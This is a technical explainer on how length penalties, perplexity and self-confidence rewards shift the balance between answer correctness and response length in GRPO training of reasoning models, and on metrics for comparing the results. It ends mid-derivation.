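# Reward Signals That Trade Answer Correctness Against Response Length

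## The three signals and the training method that uses them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. Models trained this way tend to write long responses, and researchers try to shorten the responses by changing the score. The simplest change subtracts a penalty for length. Other changes use a quantity the model already computes as it writes, either its perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model, or its confidence in its own output. All of these signals shift the balance between correctness and brevity, but by different mechanisms and not always in the same direction.

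A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus the response so far, the action is the next token, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, which maps each state to probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$.

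A response $y$ to a question $x$ consists of a chain of thought (the reasoning text) and then a final answer. In the standard procedure, which *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lays out, a program separates the two parts and compares only the final answer with a known reference answer. This gives the correctness reward:

$$R_{\text{correct}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

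The reasoning text earns nothing by itself under this reward, and it costs nothing either.

### Why the responses get long, and what that costs

The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Neither part depended on length, but responses grew steadily longer during training as the model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

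Some of that length is necessary. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used an abstract model of how information flows through a language model to prove that certain tasks require a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. These tasks include deciding whether a string of bits contains more ones than zeros and whether a path connects two points in a network. When they gave these tasks to frontier reasoning models, token use grew roughly in line with input size, and the models failed under tighter budgets. A reward that pushed length towards zero would therefore reduce accuracy on some tasks.

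A correctness reward, though, gives a right answer 1 whether it took fifty tokens or five thousand, so it doesn't favor the shorter one. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, point to models that produce thousands of tokens for questions like "what is 2 plus 3?". Part of the growth in length may even be an artefact of the training algorithm's arithmetic, as Liu and colleagues and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argue in different ways.

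Whoever runs the model pays for all this. OpenAI, for instance, bills reasoning tokens as output (*Exstill*, 2026). *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) broke down the cost of running reasoning models on seven benchmarks at published prices and found that reasoning tokens made up a median 94.7% of it.

Length also costs time, because a model produces its tokens one after another. Techniques that speed up the process still have to produce the whole chain of thought, as *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out. The two costs need not grow at the same rate. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a simulator of machine-learning hardware, models a 70-billion-parameter model that writes eight reasoning steps of about 50 tokens each where it could have written one. The wait per question grows about 6.5-fold, and the hardware needed to serve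 the same stream of questions grows about 8-fold. (The wait grows less because the model has to read the question only once in either case.)

The accuracy gained from extra tokens varies a lot. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, has an adjustable effort setting. *Exstill* quotes DeepSeek's figures for raising it from 25 to 100, which increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% but used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. In the data of Wani and colleagues, moving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from medium to its highest effort raised its score on AIME 2025 by 2.3 percentage points but lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by half a point. So on at least some tasks there are unnecessary tokens to cut, but it is difficult to cut them without also removing tokens the model needs.

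### One update of GRPO

Much of the work on shorter reasoning uses a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It has the policy answer the same question several times and uses the average reward of those responses as the expectation. One update goes like this:

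1. Sample. The current policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, and Su and Cardie used 4.
2. Score. A reward function assigns each response $y_i$ a number $r_i$.
3. Subtract the group mean. A response that did better than its siblings now has a positive score, and one that did worse has a negative score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, which puts all questions on a common scale.
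5. Adjust the policy. Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with positive scores and lowers it for responses with negative scores.

Steps 3 and 4 together produce the group advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 responses are right and the reward is correctness alone, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are right, each right response gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. In both cases, responses with the rarer outcome get the advantage that is larger in absolute value.

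Step 5 needs some care, because a large push based on a handful of samples can wreck a model. For each token, GRPO looks at the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ between its probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the response. It then maximizes

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{J_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}, \qquad J_{i,t} = \min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

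The sums run over the responses in the group and the tokens in each response, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good response stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad response stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, with weight $\beta$. Some recipes leave this term out, as Liu and colleagues do by setting $\beta$ to zero.

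This procedure gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a pointless digression in a correct response is reinforced as much as the decisive step. The advantages depend only on differences in reward within a group. If all the responses to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports this on easy problems, where the training signal vanished once accuracy reached 100%. An additional signal based on length or confidence can still separate the responses in such a group, since they will differ in these respects even when they agree on the answer.

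The additional signal changes only step 2 of the algorithm, which is a large part of why changing the reward is a popular way to shorten reasoning.

### Length

Length is the number of tokens in the response, $|y|$. Su and Cardie give the plainest way to use it:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{correct}}(y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the length penalty. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the starting value for the paper's own adaptive method, the penalty for a thousand extra tokens equals the reward for a correct answer. The model may collapse into very short wrong answers if $\lambda$ is too large, and its responses hardly shrink if $\lambda$ is too small. Each setting yields a different model, and the useful settings are those on the frontier, where no other model tested is both more accurate and shorter in its responses.

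There are many variants. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, use a version for their controlled experiments that divides the length by the maximum allowed in training, so that the penalty stays between 0 and 1. Other designs apply the penalty only to correct responses, on the reasoning that a wrong answer deserves no credit for being quick:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{correct}}(y)\,\big(1 - \lambda\,|y|\big)$$

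Every variant of the length penalty ignores content, so a repeated sentence and an essential calculation receive the same penalty if they have the same number of tokens. This is a problem because models can also write too little. He, Zhou and colleagues describe models that give up too early on hard questions, and a uniform penalty discourages longer responses to those questions too.

### Perplexity, and the three texts it can measure

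Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a response $y$ to a question $x$, with $y_{<t}$ standing for the tokens before position $t$, this works out to

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \Big(\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)^{-1/|y|}$$

In other words, perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the model gave every token in the text a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 means it gave every token a probability of 1.

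The perplexity formula works for any text, and papers on reasoning rewards apply it to different texts, so "a perplexity reward" can refer to at least three rewards that train a model in different ways.

One option is the perplexity of the model's own response, given the question. Low perplexity means that the model assigned high probability to the words it produced. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, note that perplexity and average log-probability always select the same response as the most certain, because one is a decreasing function of the other. A reward for low perplexity therefore rewards the model's confidence in its own response, and it requires no reference answer.

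Another option compares two perplexities of the same response, one with the question in view and one without. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, define

$$R_{\text{SA}} = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{PPL}(y) - \text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)},\,-1,\,1\Big)$$

and add it to the correctness reward with a weight. If a response has a perplexity of 2.0 on its own and 1.2 when the question precedes it, the score is 0.4. The score is high when the text makes sense only as a response to this particular question. It is low for generic filler, which is about as predictable without the question as with it.

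Han and colleagues show how each token contributes to the score, using a word problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. The first "Janet" and the first "16" in the response score high because the question makes them predictable and nothing earlier in the response does. A second "Janet" scores low because the response has already made the name predictable. As a response goes on, it runs out of new information to take from the question, so later tokens tend to lower the average. The formula therefore favours short responses, even though it has no explicit length term.

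The last option measures a text that the model did not write at all, namely the reference answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, let the model produce a chain of thought $z$, place the reference answer $a^\star$ after it, and read off how likely the model finds that answer:

$$R = \log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid x, z)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens in $a^\star$ gives the average log-probability, which is the negative logarithm of the perplexity. Computing it takes a single pass through the model, which doesn't have to generate its own final answer. Without the logarithm and the division, the quantity is the probability that the model would produce exactly the reference answer after this chain of thought, so it equals the expected correctness reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* uses this form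 under the name VeriFree.

Reference-answer likelihood is thus similar to the correctness reward but graded, and it rises when the reasoning makes the *right* answer likely. Low perplexity of the model's own response shows only that the model assigned that response high probability. A chain of thought that leads confidently to a wrong answer therefore scores well on perplexity but poorly on reference-answer likelihood.

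### Self-confidence

Self-confidence rewards use only the model's own probabilities. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect the formulas in use. Besides the average log-probability, which is own-response perplexity under another name, the main ones are these:

- Sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response: $\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.
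- Negative token entropy. At each position the entropy is $H_t = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of vocabulary token $j$. It is zero if the model is certain of the next token and largest if all tokens are equally likely. The reward is the average of $-H_t$ over the response.
- Self-certainty, the average distance of the next-token distribution from a uniform one. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the formula is $-\frac{1}{|y|\,V}\sum_t \sum_j \log(V \cdot p_{t,j})$.

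Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, whereas the other signals are averages. Each additional token shrinks the product or leaves it unchanged, so a hundred tokens with probability 0.99 each have a sequence probability of only about 0.37. The averages have no built-in length penalty.

Entropy and self-certainty both increase confidence, but they weight the vocabulary differently. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so tokens that the model would almost never choose hardly affect it. Self-certainty weights every token equally, which makes it very sensitive to how improbable the unlikely tokens are. For example, in a toy vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 and the self-certainty is 2.08. If most of the leftover probability moves to one of the unlikely tokens, giving 0.97, 0.0298, 0.0001 and 0.0001,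 the entropy drops slightly to 0.14. The self-certainty nearly doubles to 4.10, even though the probability of the most likely token hasn't changed.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the correctness reward in the GRPO advantage formula with self-certainty. The model then trains on questions with no answer key, and training raises the probability of the responses in which it was more certain than in the others in the group.

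### Three responses to one question

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much these signals can differ. The question is "What is 17 times 24?" (the answer is 408), and the group has three responses. Response A works out the correct answer in 40 tokens. Response B is also correct but takes 400 tokens, most of them rechecking the answer. Response C gives a wrong answer in 10 tokens. The table shows the GRPO advantage of each response under three rewards: correctness alone, correctness with a length penalty on correct answers only ($\lambda = 0.001$), and average log-probability alone.

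| Response | Answer | Tokens | Geometric-mean token probability | Perplexity | Advantage: correctness | Advantage: length penalty | Advantage: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 40 | 0.90 | 1.11 | +0.71 | +1.11 | −1.17 |
| B | right | 400 | 0.93 | 1.08 | +0.71 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| C | wrong | 10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | −1.41 | −1.31 | +1.27 |

Rewarding correctness alone reinforces A and B equally, even though A is shorter. With the length penalty, the rewards are 0.96 for A, 0.60 for B and 0 for C, so training still reinforces B, but much less than A. If the penalty strength $\lambda$ exceeds 1/400, B's reward falls below zero and the wrong answer C ranks above the correct answer B.

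Raw confidence reverses the order, ranking C first, B second, and A, the short correct response, last. Sequence probability also ranks C first, at 0.74, but puts A (0.015) far above B (about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³), because B's probability is a product of 400 factors. Token entropy and self-certainty depend on the full distribution at each step, so the table's figures aren't enough to determine how they would rank the three responses.

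The example gives C the highest token probabilities by construction, so it doesn't show that confidence generally favours wrong answers. A model that was surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones would rank the responses differently. A confidence reward therefore depends on how well the model's confidence tracks correctness, whereas the length penalty here uses the answer key to determine correctness.

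## How the trade-off between accuracy and length is measured

The trained model depends on the penalty strength, so comparing two rewards means comparing two sets of models, one set for each reward, trained at different penalty strengths. Every model has an accuracy and a mean response length, and the reward that gives higher accuracy may also give longer responses.

### Dominance and the frontier

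One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) defines the frontier as the set of models that no other model dominates, and proves that any finite set of models has exactly one frontier.

To draw a frontier for a length penalty, researchers train one model per penalty strength from the same starting point. They test all the models on the same questions, plot accuracy against mean response length, and discard every model that another dominates. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) varies one coefficient to produce a family of models this way, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) runs such sweeps for several kinds of penalty. Han and colleagues claim that self-aligned reward gives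 a better frontier.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model with six models trained from it under different rewards. The original model averages 42.3% accuracy and 9,988 tokens per response over six benchmarks. A version trained with an adaptive penalty reaches 46.5% with 4,367 tokens. It dominates the original and four of the other trained models, so this procedure discards those five. The only other model on the frontier has a fixed penalty on each reasoning step and scores 42.7% with 2,930 tokens. The frontier doesn't determine whether the adaptive version's additional 3.8 points of accuracy are worth about 1,400 more tokens per response.

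Many papers report only one checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) for each method. *DLER* (2025), for instance, compares its models with checkpoints released by other groups, typically one per method and model size. This can show that one model dominates another, but not that one reward is better than another, because the losing reward might have done better at a different strength. Often neither model dominates. Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, tested a range of methods on seven datasets. On most of them, one standard length penalty neither dominated the alternatives nor lost to them on both accuracy and length.

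### Cutting one model's responses short

A less compute-intensive way to get a curve of accuracy against length is to stop one model's reasoning at various points and make it answer. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for six models on four groups of benchmarks in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking in Reasoning Models*. They sampled 16 chains of thought per question, cut each one at intervals of about 256 tokens, and sampled 16 answers from every cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the point where accuracy first reached its maximum, and answers after the full reasoning were 9 percentage points less accurate than answers at that point.

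The 9-point figure may be partly an artefact, because the maximum is the highest of many noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy on a question were 50% at every cut, the highest estimate from 32 cuts with 16 answers each would be around 75% on average. Further reasoning would then appear to reduce accuracy substantially even though it had no effect.

Guan and colleagues also use these measurements to draw frontiers for three ways of deciding when to stop: choosing between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question, setting a token limit for each question, and stopping each response individually. They choose the stopping points in hindsight from the measured accuracies, so the frontiers are upper bounds for stopping rules, not results a deployed system could achieve.

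These upper bounds don't apply to training, because training changes the text itself. A model trained to be brief may reach the key step earlier than the original model does. Rakotonirina and colleagues have some evidence for this. They cut the original model's reasoning where the correct answer first appeared, which requires the answer key, and their trained models still dominated this baseline on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

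### The accuracy-efficiency score

If neither of two models dominates the other, ranking them requires an exchange rate between accuracy and tokens. The most common choice is the accuracy-efficiency score (AES), which Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *O1-Pruner*. Let $A_0$ and $L_0$ be the accuracy and mean length of a baseline model, and $A$ and $L$ those of the model under test. With the relative changes $\Delta L = (L_0 - L)/L_0$ and $\Delta A = (A - A_0)/A_0$, and the paper's default weights of 1, 3 and 5, the score is

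$$\text{AES} = \begin{cases} \Delta L + 3\,\Delta A & \text{if } \Delta A \ge 0 \\ \Delta L - 5\,|\Delta A| & \text{if } \Delta A < 0 \end{cases}$$

A 1% relative gain in accuracy counts as much as a 3% cut in tokens, and a 1% relative loss cancels a 5% cut. A model that halves the length of its responses can therefore lose a tenth of its accuracy and keep the same score.

When accuracy falls, the scores in the results table of *O1-Pruner* don't follow this formula. A prompt asking for fast solutions lowered one model's accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems) from 89.2% to 81.7% and its length from 530 to 447 tokens. The formula gives about −0.26, but the table has 0.41, which comes from adding three times the accuracy loss instead of subtracting five times the loss. Other entries with accuracy losses show the same error. The error raises the competing methods' scores, so O1-Pruner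 still ranks first after correction.

Because the score uses relative changes, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 81% lowers it as much as a fall from 20% to 18%. On a 30-question test with a baseline of 20%, one more correct answer raises the score by 0.5 and one fewer lowers it by 0.83. Either change can outweigh the effect of any plausible difference in length.

Because the weights are unequal, the score also depends on whether results are averaged across benchmarks before or after scoring. Suppose a model's length is unchanged, and its accuracy rises by 10% on one benchmark and falls by 10% on another with the same baseline accuracy. Its average accuracy is unchanged, so a score computed from the averages is 0. *Lightning Weave* (2026) instead scores each benchmark and then averages the scores, which would give −0.1 here. For the same reason, a model identical to the baseline would score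 slightly below 0 on average from random error alone.

The score also depends on the baseline. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) uses two baselines, the untrained model and a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Against the untrained model, ordinary GRPO gets a negative score at two of three model sizes because the increase in length outweighs the gain in accuracy. A method can therefore score well against GRPO just by removing the length GRPO added.

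Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiReason-Bench*, object that the score is piecewise and relies on hand-picked weights. (They also call it discontinuous, but it has only a kink at $\Delta A = 0$, not a jump.) Their alternative, the E³-Score, compares the odds of a correct answer, $A/(1-A)$, with the baseline's odds. Writing $r_{\text{acc}}$ for that ratio and $r_{\text{tok}} = L_0/L$, the default version is a weighted harmonic mean:

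$$E^3 = \left(\frac{A_0}{r_{\text{acc}}} + \frac{1-A_0}{r_{\text{tok}}}\right)^{-1}$$

Odds give more weight to accuracy gains near 100%, because going from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds. The harmonic mean prevents large token savings from making up for a large loss of accuracy. Using either measure still involves a choice about what a token is worth, but the choice is less visible than with three explicit weights.

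### Overthinking-adjusted accuracy

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, start from individual responses instead of averages. For a threshold of $t$ tokens, overthinking-adjusted accuracy is the share of responses that are both correct and shorter than $t$:

$$\text{OAA}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[T_i < t]$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and $T_i$ is its token count. Plotting this against $t$ gives a rising curve, and the score is the area under the curve up to a maximum $t_{\max}$, divided by $t_{\max}$. Because each response has a fixed length, the area simplifies to

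$$\text{AUC}_{\text{OAA}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \cdot \max\!\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{T_i}{t_{\max}}\Big)$$

A correct response's score falls in proportion to its length and is zero from $t_{\max}$ onwards, while a wrong response scores zero at any length. The score can be computed without a baseline model, but it depends heavily on $t_{\max}$. Aggarwal and colleagues set $t_{\max}$ to 1,000 tokens for a benchmark of simple questions. Magistral-Small answered 95.7% of them correctly, but its area was only 6.4% because it used 3,303 reasoning tokens on average.

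Rakotonirina and colleagues set $t_{\max}$ to the original model's mean length on each dataset and report an average area of 71.6 for a model whose average accuracy is 69.9%. Under the formula, the area cannot exceed the accuracy, because no response can contribute more than its correctness. They must have calculated the areas some other way, so the accuracies and lengths in the paper are a safer guide to its results.

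### Three models, three winners

This example uses three invented models trained from a baseline with 80% accuracy and 4,000 tokens per response. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model's responses all have the same length, and $t_{\max}$ is the baseline's response length.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | AES | AUC (OAA) | E³-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 3,000 | 0.33 | 0.21 | **1.17** |
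| B | 80% | 2,000 | **0.50** | 0.40 | 1.11 |
| C | 72% | 1,000 | 0.25 | **0.54** | 0.77 |

All three models are on the frontier, and each is best on one score. B has the highest AES because it halves the length without losing accuracy. C's accuracy is a tenth lower than the baseline's, which reduces its AES by 0.5, but it has the largest area because its correct responses are short.

Any of the three models can have the largest area, depending on $t_{\max}$. C has the largest area for values up to 11,000 tokens, B between 11,000 and 43,000, and A above that. If a paper reports only the area and not how $t_{\max}$ was chosen, readers learn little about which model is preferable.

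The two measures also rank real models differently. Of the two frontier models in *Stepwise Penalization*, the one with the adaptive penalty has the higher AES by the formula (0.86 against 0.74), but the one with the fixed penalty gives more correct answers per thousand tokens (0.15 against 0.11).

### Choosing a checkpoint

A natural way to choose among a training run's checkpoints is to pick the one with the shortest responses among those whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the original model's. *CRAFT* (2026), which tunes prompts rather than models, similarly reports the fewest tokens among prompts that keep at least 95% of the initial test score.

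This rule tends to select checkpoints whose measured accuracy is higher than their true accuracy. Suppose the tolerance is 2 points and the standard error of each measurement is also 2 points. A checkpoint that has truly lost 4 points will still pass about 16% of the time. With five such checkpoints and independent errors, at least one passes 58% of the time, and the rule then selects it over longer checkpoints that are actually within the tolerance.

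Reported accuracy also depends on how the checkpoint is chosen. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) recomputed its results under several selection rules. Compared with stopping every run at the same training budget, choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark added 1.98 points for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the paper's own. According to the paper, most work in this area doesn't specify its selection rule. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, reports that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when the sample grew to 500.

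The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using different questions from those in the final test. *PragReST* (2026) builds a separate selection set, evaluates all of a model's checkpoints on it, and picks the one with the highest accuracy.

### Failed responses and token limits

Mean length is sensitive to a few very long responses. Suppose 90 of 100 responses take 2,000 tokens and the other 10 repeat themselves until they hit a limit of 32,768. The mean is about 5,080. If training makes those 10 responses stop at 2,000 tokens but their answers are still wrong, the mean falls by 61% while accuracy and the other 90 responses stay the same. This reduction is useful, but it doesn't show that the model reasons more concisely. Such cases are realistic. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that responses close to the 32,768-token limit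 were almost always incorrect.

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separate the possible causes. They measure correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens and split the figure into three factors:

$$E_0 = 1000 \cdot \frac{P(\text{finished}) \cdot P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished})}{\text{mean tokens}}$$

In tests on a logic benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inefficient mainly because it often hit the token limit, while many other models finished but gave wrong answers. Separating these causes of inefficiency requires recording only whether each response was correct, how many tokens it used, and whether it hit the limit.

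The token limit used in testing can determine which model scores higher. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on responses of at most 8,192 tokens and tested it on AIME 2024 under two limits. With 32,768 tokens allowed, the original model scored 55.3% and the trained one 54.4%. With 8,192 allowed, the scores were 39.3% and 51.7%. The original model's score fell more under the shorter limit because it often needs more than 8,192 tokens to finish. Limits vary between papers. *ATTNPO* (2026) evaluates at 16,000 tokens, and Rakotonirina and colleagues allow up to 40,000 on mathematics.

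### What counts as a token

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different model families use different tokenizers, so the same response can have different lengths in two families. *Lightning Weave* counts tokens with the tokenizer of the model being tested. Raw counts are therefore comparable when all the models come from the same starting model, but only roughly comparable across families.

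Papers also differ in which tokens they count. *BFS-PO* (2026) counts only the chain of thought in one of its two test protocols and adds the final answer in the other. Aggarwal and colleagues count only tokens that a model marks as thinking, so a model with no thinking mode has a length of zero on their benchmark, however long its answer is. With this count, a model's output could appear to get shorter if the model moved its reasoning from the marked section into the answer. Total generated tokens are therefore the safer measure.

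Token counts only approximate computation, because generating a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by using floating-point operations instead. This distinction matters less when comparing rewards on a single starting model.

### Small tests

AIME 2024 has 30 questions. If a model answers each of them once and gets half right, the standard error of its accuracy is

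$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 18 points in each direction. With independent errors, the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 13 points, which is larger than most of the accuracy changes at issue here.

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores on the smaller tests varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. They recommend at least ten seeds for tests of this size. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) sampled eight responses per question on AIME 2024, and a single evaluation still had a standard deviation of about 2 to 6 points.

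Sampling more responses reduces only part of the error. With 64 responses to each of the 30 questions, the error from sampling is at most about 1.1 points. But a model that always solved half the questions and never solved the others would score 50% in every repetition, and the standard error for its accuracy on *new* questions of the same kind would still be 9 points. Testing both models on the same questions helps because differences in difficulty affect both and partly cancel, but reducing the remaining error requires more questions.

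Results also vary between training runs. *Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation seed, which changes the responses sampled from one fixed model, from a training seed, which produces a new model. Error bars over evaluation seeds do not show whether another training run would produce similar results. The paper also advises against drawing conclusions from differences below about 6 points on AMC23, a 40-question test.

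### Current practice and a fair comparison

Papers from 2025 and 2026 nearly always report accuracy and mean length, and usually average accuracy over several responses per question. AES is the most common single score among those discussed here. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026), *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) and *APR* (2026) also use it, with the weights 1, 3 and 5. Overthinking-adjusted accuracy is less common, though *Think Right* (2025) reports it. Even with the same weights, AES values aren't comparable between papers if the baselines, token limits or benchmarks differ.

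A fair comparison of two reward signals must change only the reward. Both models must be trained from the same starting model on the same questions, with the same number of updates, number of responses per question and maximum length. They must then be tested on the same questions, with the same sampling settings, token limit and method of counting tokens. Nohara and colleagues come close to this in their sweeps. Within each setting, they train all models for the same number of steps, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens that fewer than 10% of responses exceeded at the start. They also report mode accuracy, the share of questions for which a model's most frequent answer is right.

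Both rewards also need comparable tuning, since a well-tuned new reward will often beat an old one whose strength was set arbitrarily. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) addresses this when it compares a uniform penalty per token with a reward that penalizes some tokens more than others. It used the most accurate of the uniform-penalty models with responses of similar length, which averaged 5,224 tokens. Two models trained with the other reward averaged 5,113 and 4,870 tokens and were 3.9 and 2.8 points more accurate, respectively. The paper left out a third model because no uniform-penalty model produced responses as short. Matching on length avoids having to set an exchange rate between accuracy and length.

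If the frontiers cover similar ranges of length, another option is hypervolume, which *CRAFT* uses for its prompts. Hypervolume is the area that a frontier dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. It summarizes a whole family of models instead of one, but it depends on the choice of reference point.

Some self-confidence rewards have no length coefficient to vary. Evaluators can instead plot accuracy against response length for checkpoints from different stages of training, as long as they do the same for the competing reward.

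Testing two rewards at five strengths with three training seeds each requires 30 training runs. In Nohara and colleagues' experiments, the slowest run in each setting took at least 576 GPU-hours, and 30 runs of that length would take about 17,000. The amount of compute required is probably one reason why so many papers report a single checkpoint.

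## What the formulas imply for length penalties

Training runs are expensive, but some effects of a length penalty follow from its formula alone. The simplest is a break-even rule. Suppose that a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly when it writes $L$ tokens. If the reward is correctness minus $\lambda$ times length, the expected reward is $p - \lambda L$, and $\Delta L$ extra tokens increase it only if

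$$\Delta p > \lambda\,\Delta L$$

At $\lambda = 0.0001$, another 1,000 tokens pay off only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

This price per token is the same for every question, which causes trouble on hard ones. Take a question where 2,000 tokens give a 10% chance of success and 4,000 tokens give 20%. Doubling the length doubles the success rate, but the expected reward falls from −0.1 to −0.2. A model that guesses at once and is always wrong gets about 0, which beats both. (Some training runs that penalized wrong answers have in fact collapsed.)

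If the penalty applies only to correct responses, the expected reward is $p(1 - \lambda L)$, where $L$ is now the length of the correct responses. The ranking on the hard question then reverses:

| Question | Tokens | Chance of success | Expected reward, all responses penalized | Expected reward, only correct responses penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | almost none | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 10% | −0.10 | 0.08 |
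| Hard | 4,000 | 20% | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| Easy | 2,000 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Easy | 4,000 | 95% | 0.55 | 0.57 |

With the correct-only penalty, and for $L_2$ below $1/\lambda$, going from $L_1$ tokens and success rate $p_1$ to $L_2$ tokens pays off if

$$\Delta p > \lambda\,\Delta L \cdot \frac{p_1}{1-\lambda L_2}$$

On the hard question, the extra 2,000 tokens have to raise accuracy by only 3.3 points under the correct-only penalty, instead of 20. For these two lengths, the thresholds are equal at $p_1 = 60\%$, and above that the correct-only penalty is stricter. It therefore discourages long reasoning less where success is rare than where the model usually succeeds, which is roughly what a developer would want.

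Both calculations assume that the model can adjust its length for each question and that training maximizes expected reward. GRPO doesn't quite maximize expected reward, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group.

### How the penalty strength cancels

Suppose every response in a group is correct. Each reward is $1 - \lambda L_i$, so the group mean is $1 - \lambda \bar{L}$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda\sigma_L$, where $\bar{L}$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths. The advantage is

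$$A_i = \frac{(1-\lambda L_i) - (1-\lambda \bar{L})}{\lambda\,\sigma_L} = \frac{\bar{L} - L_i}{\sigma_L}$$

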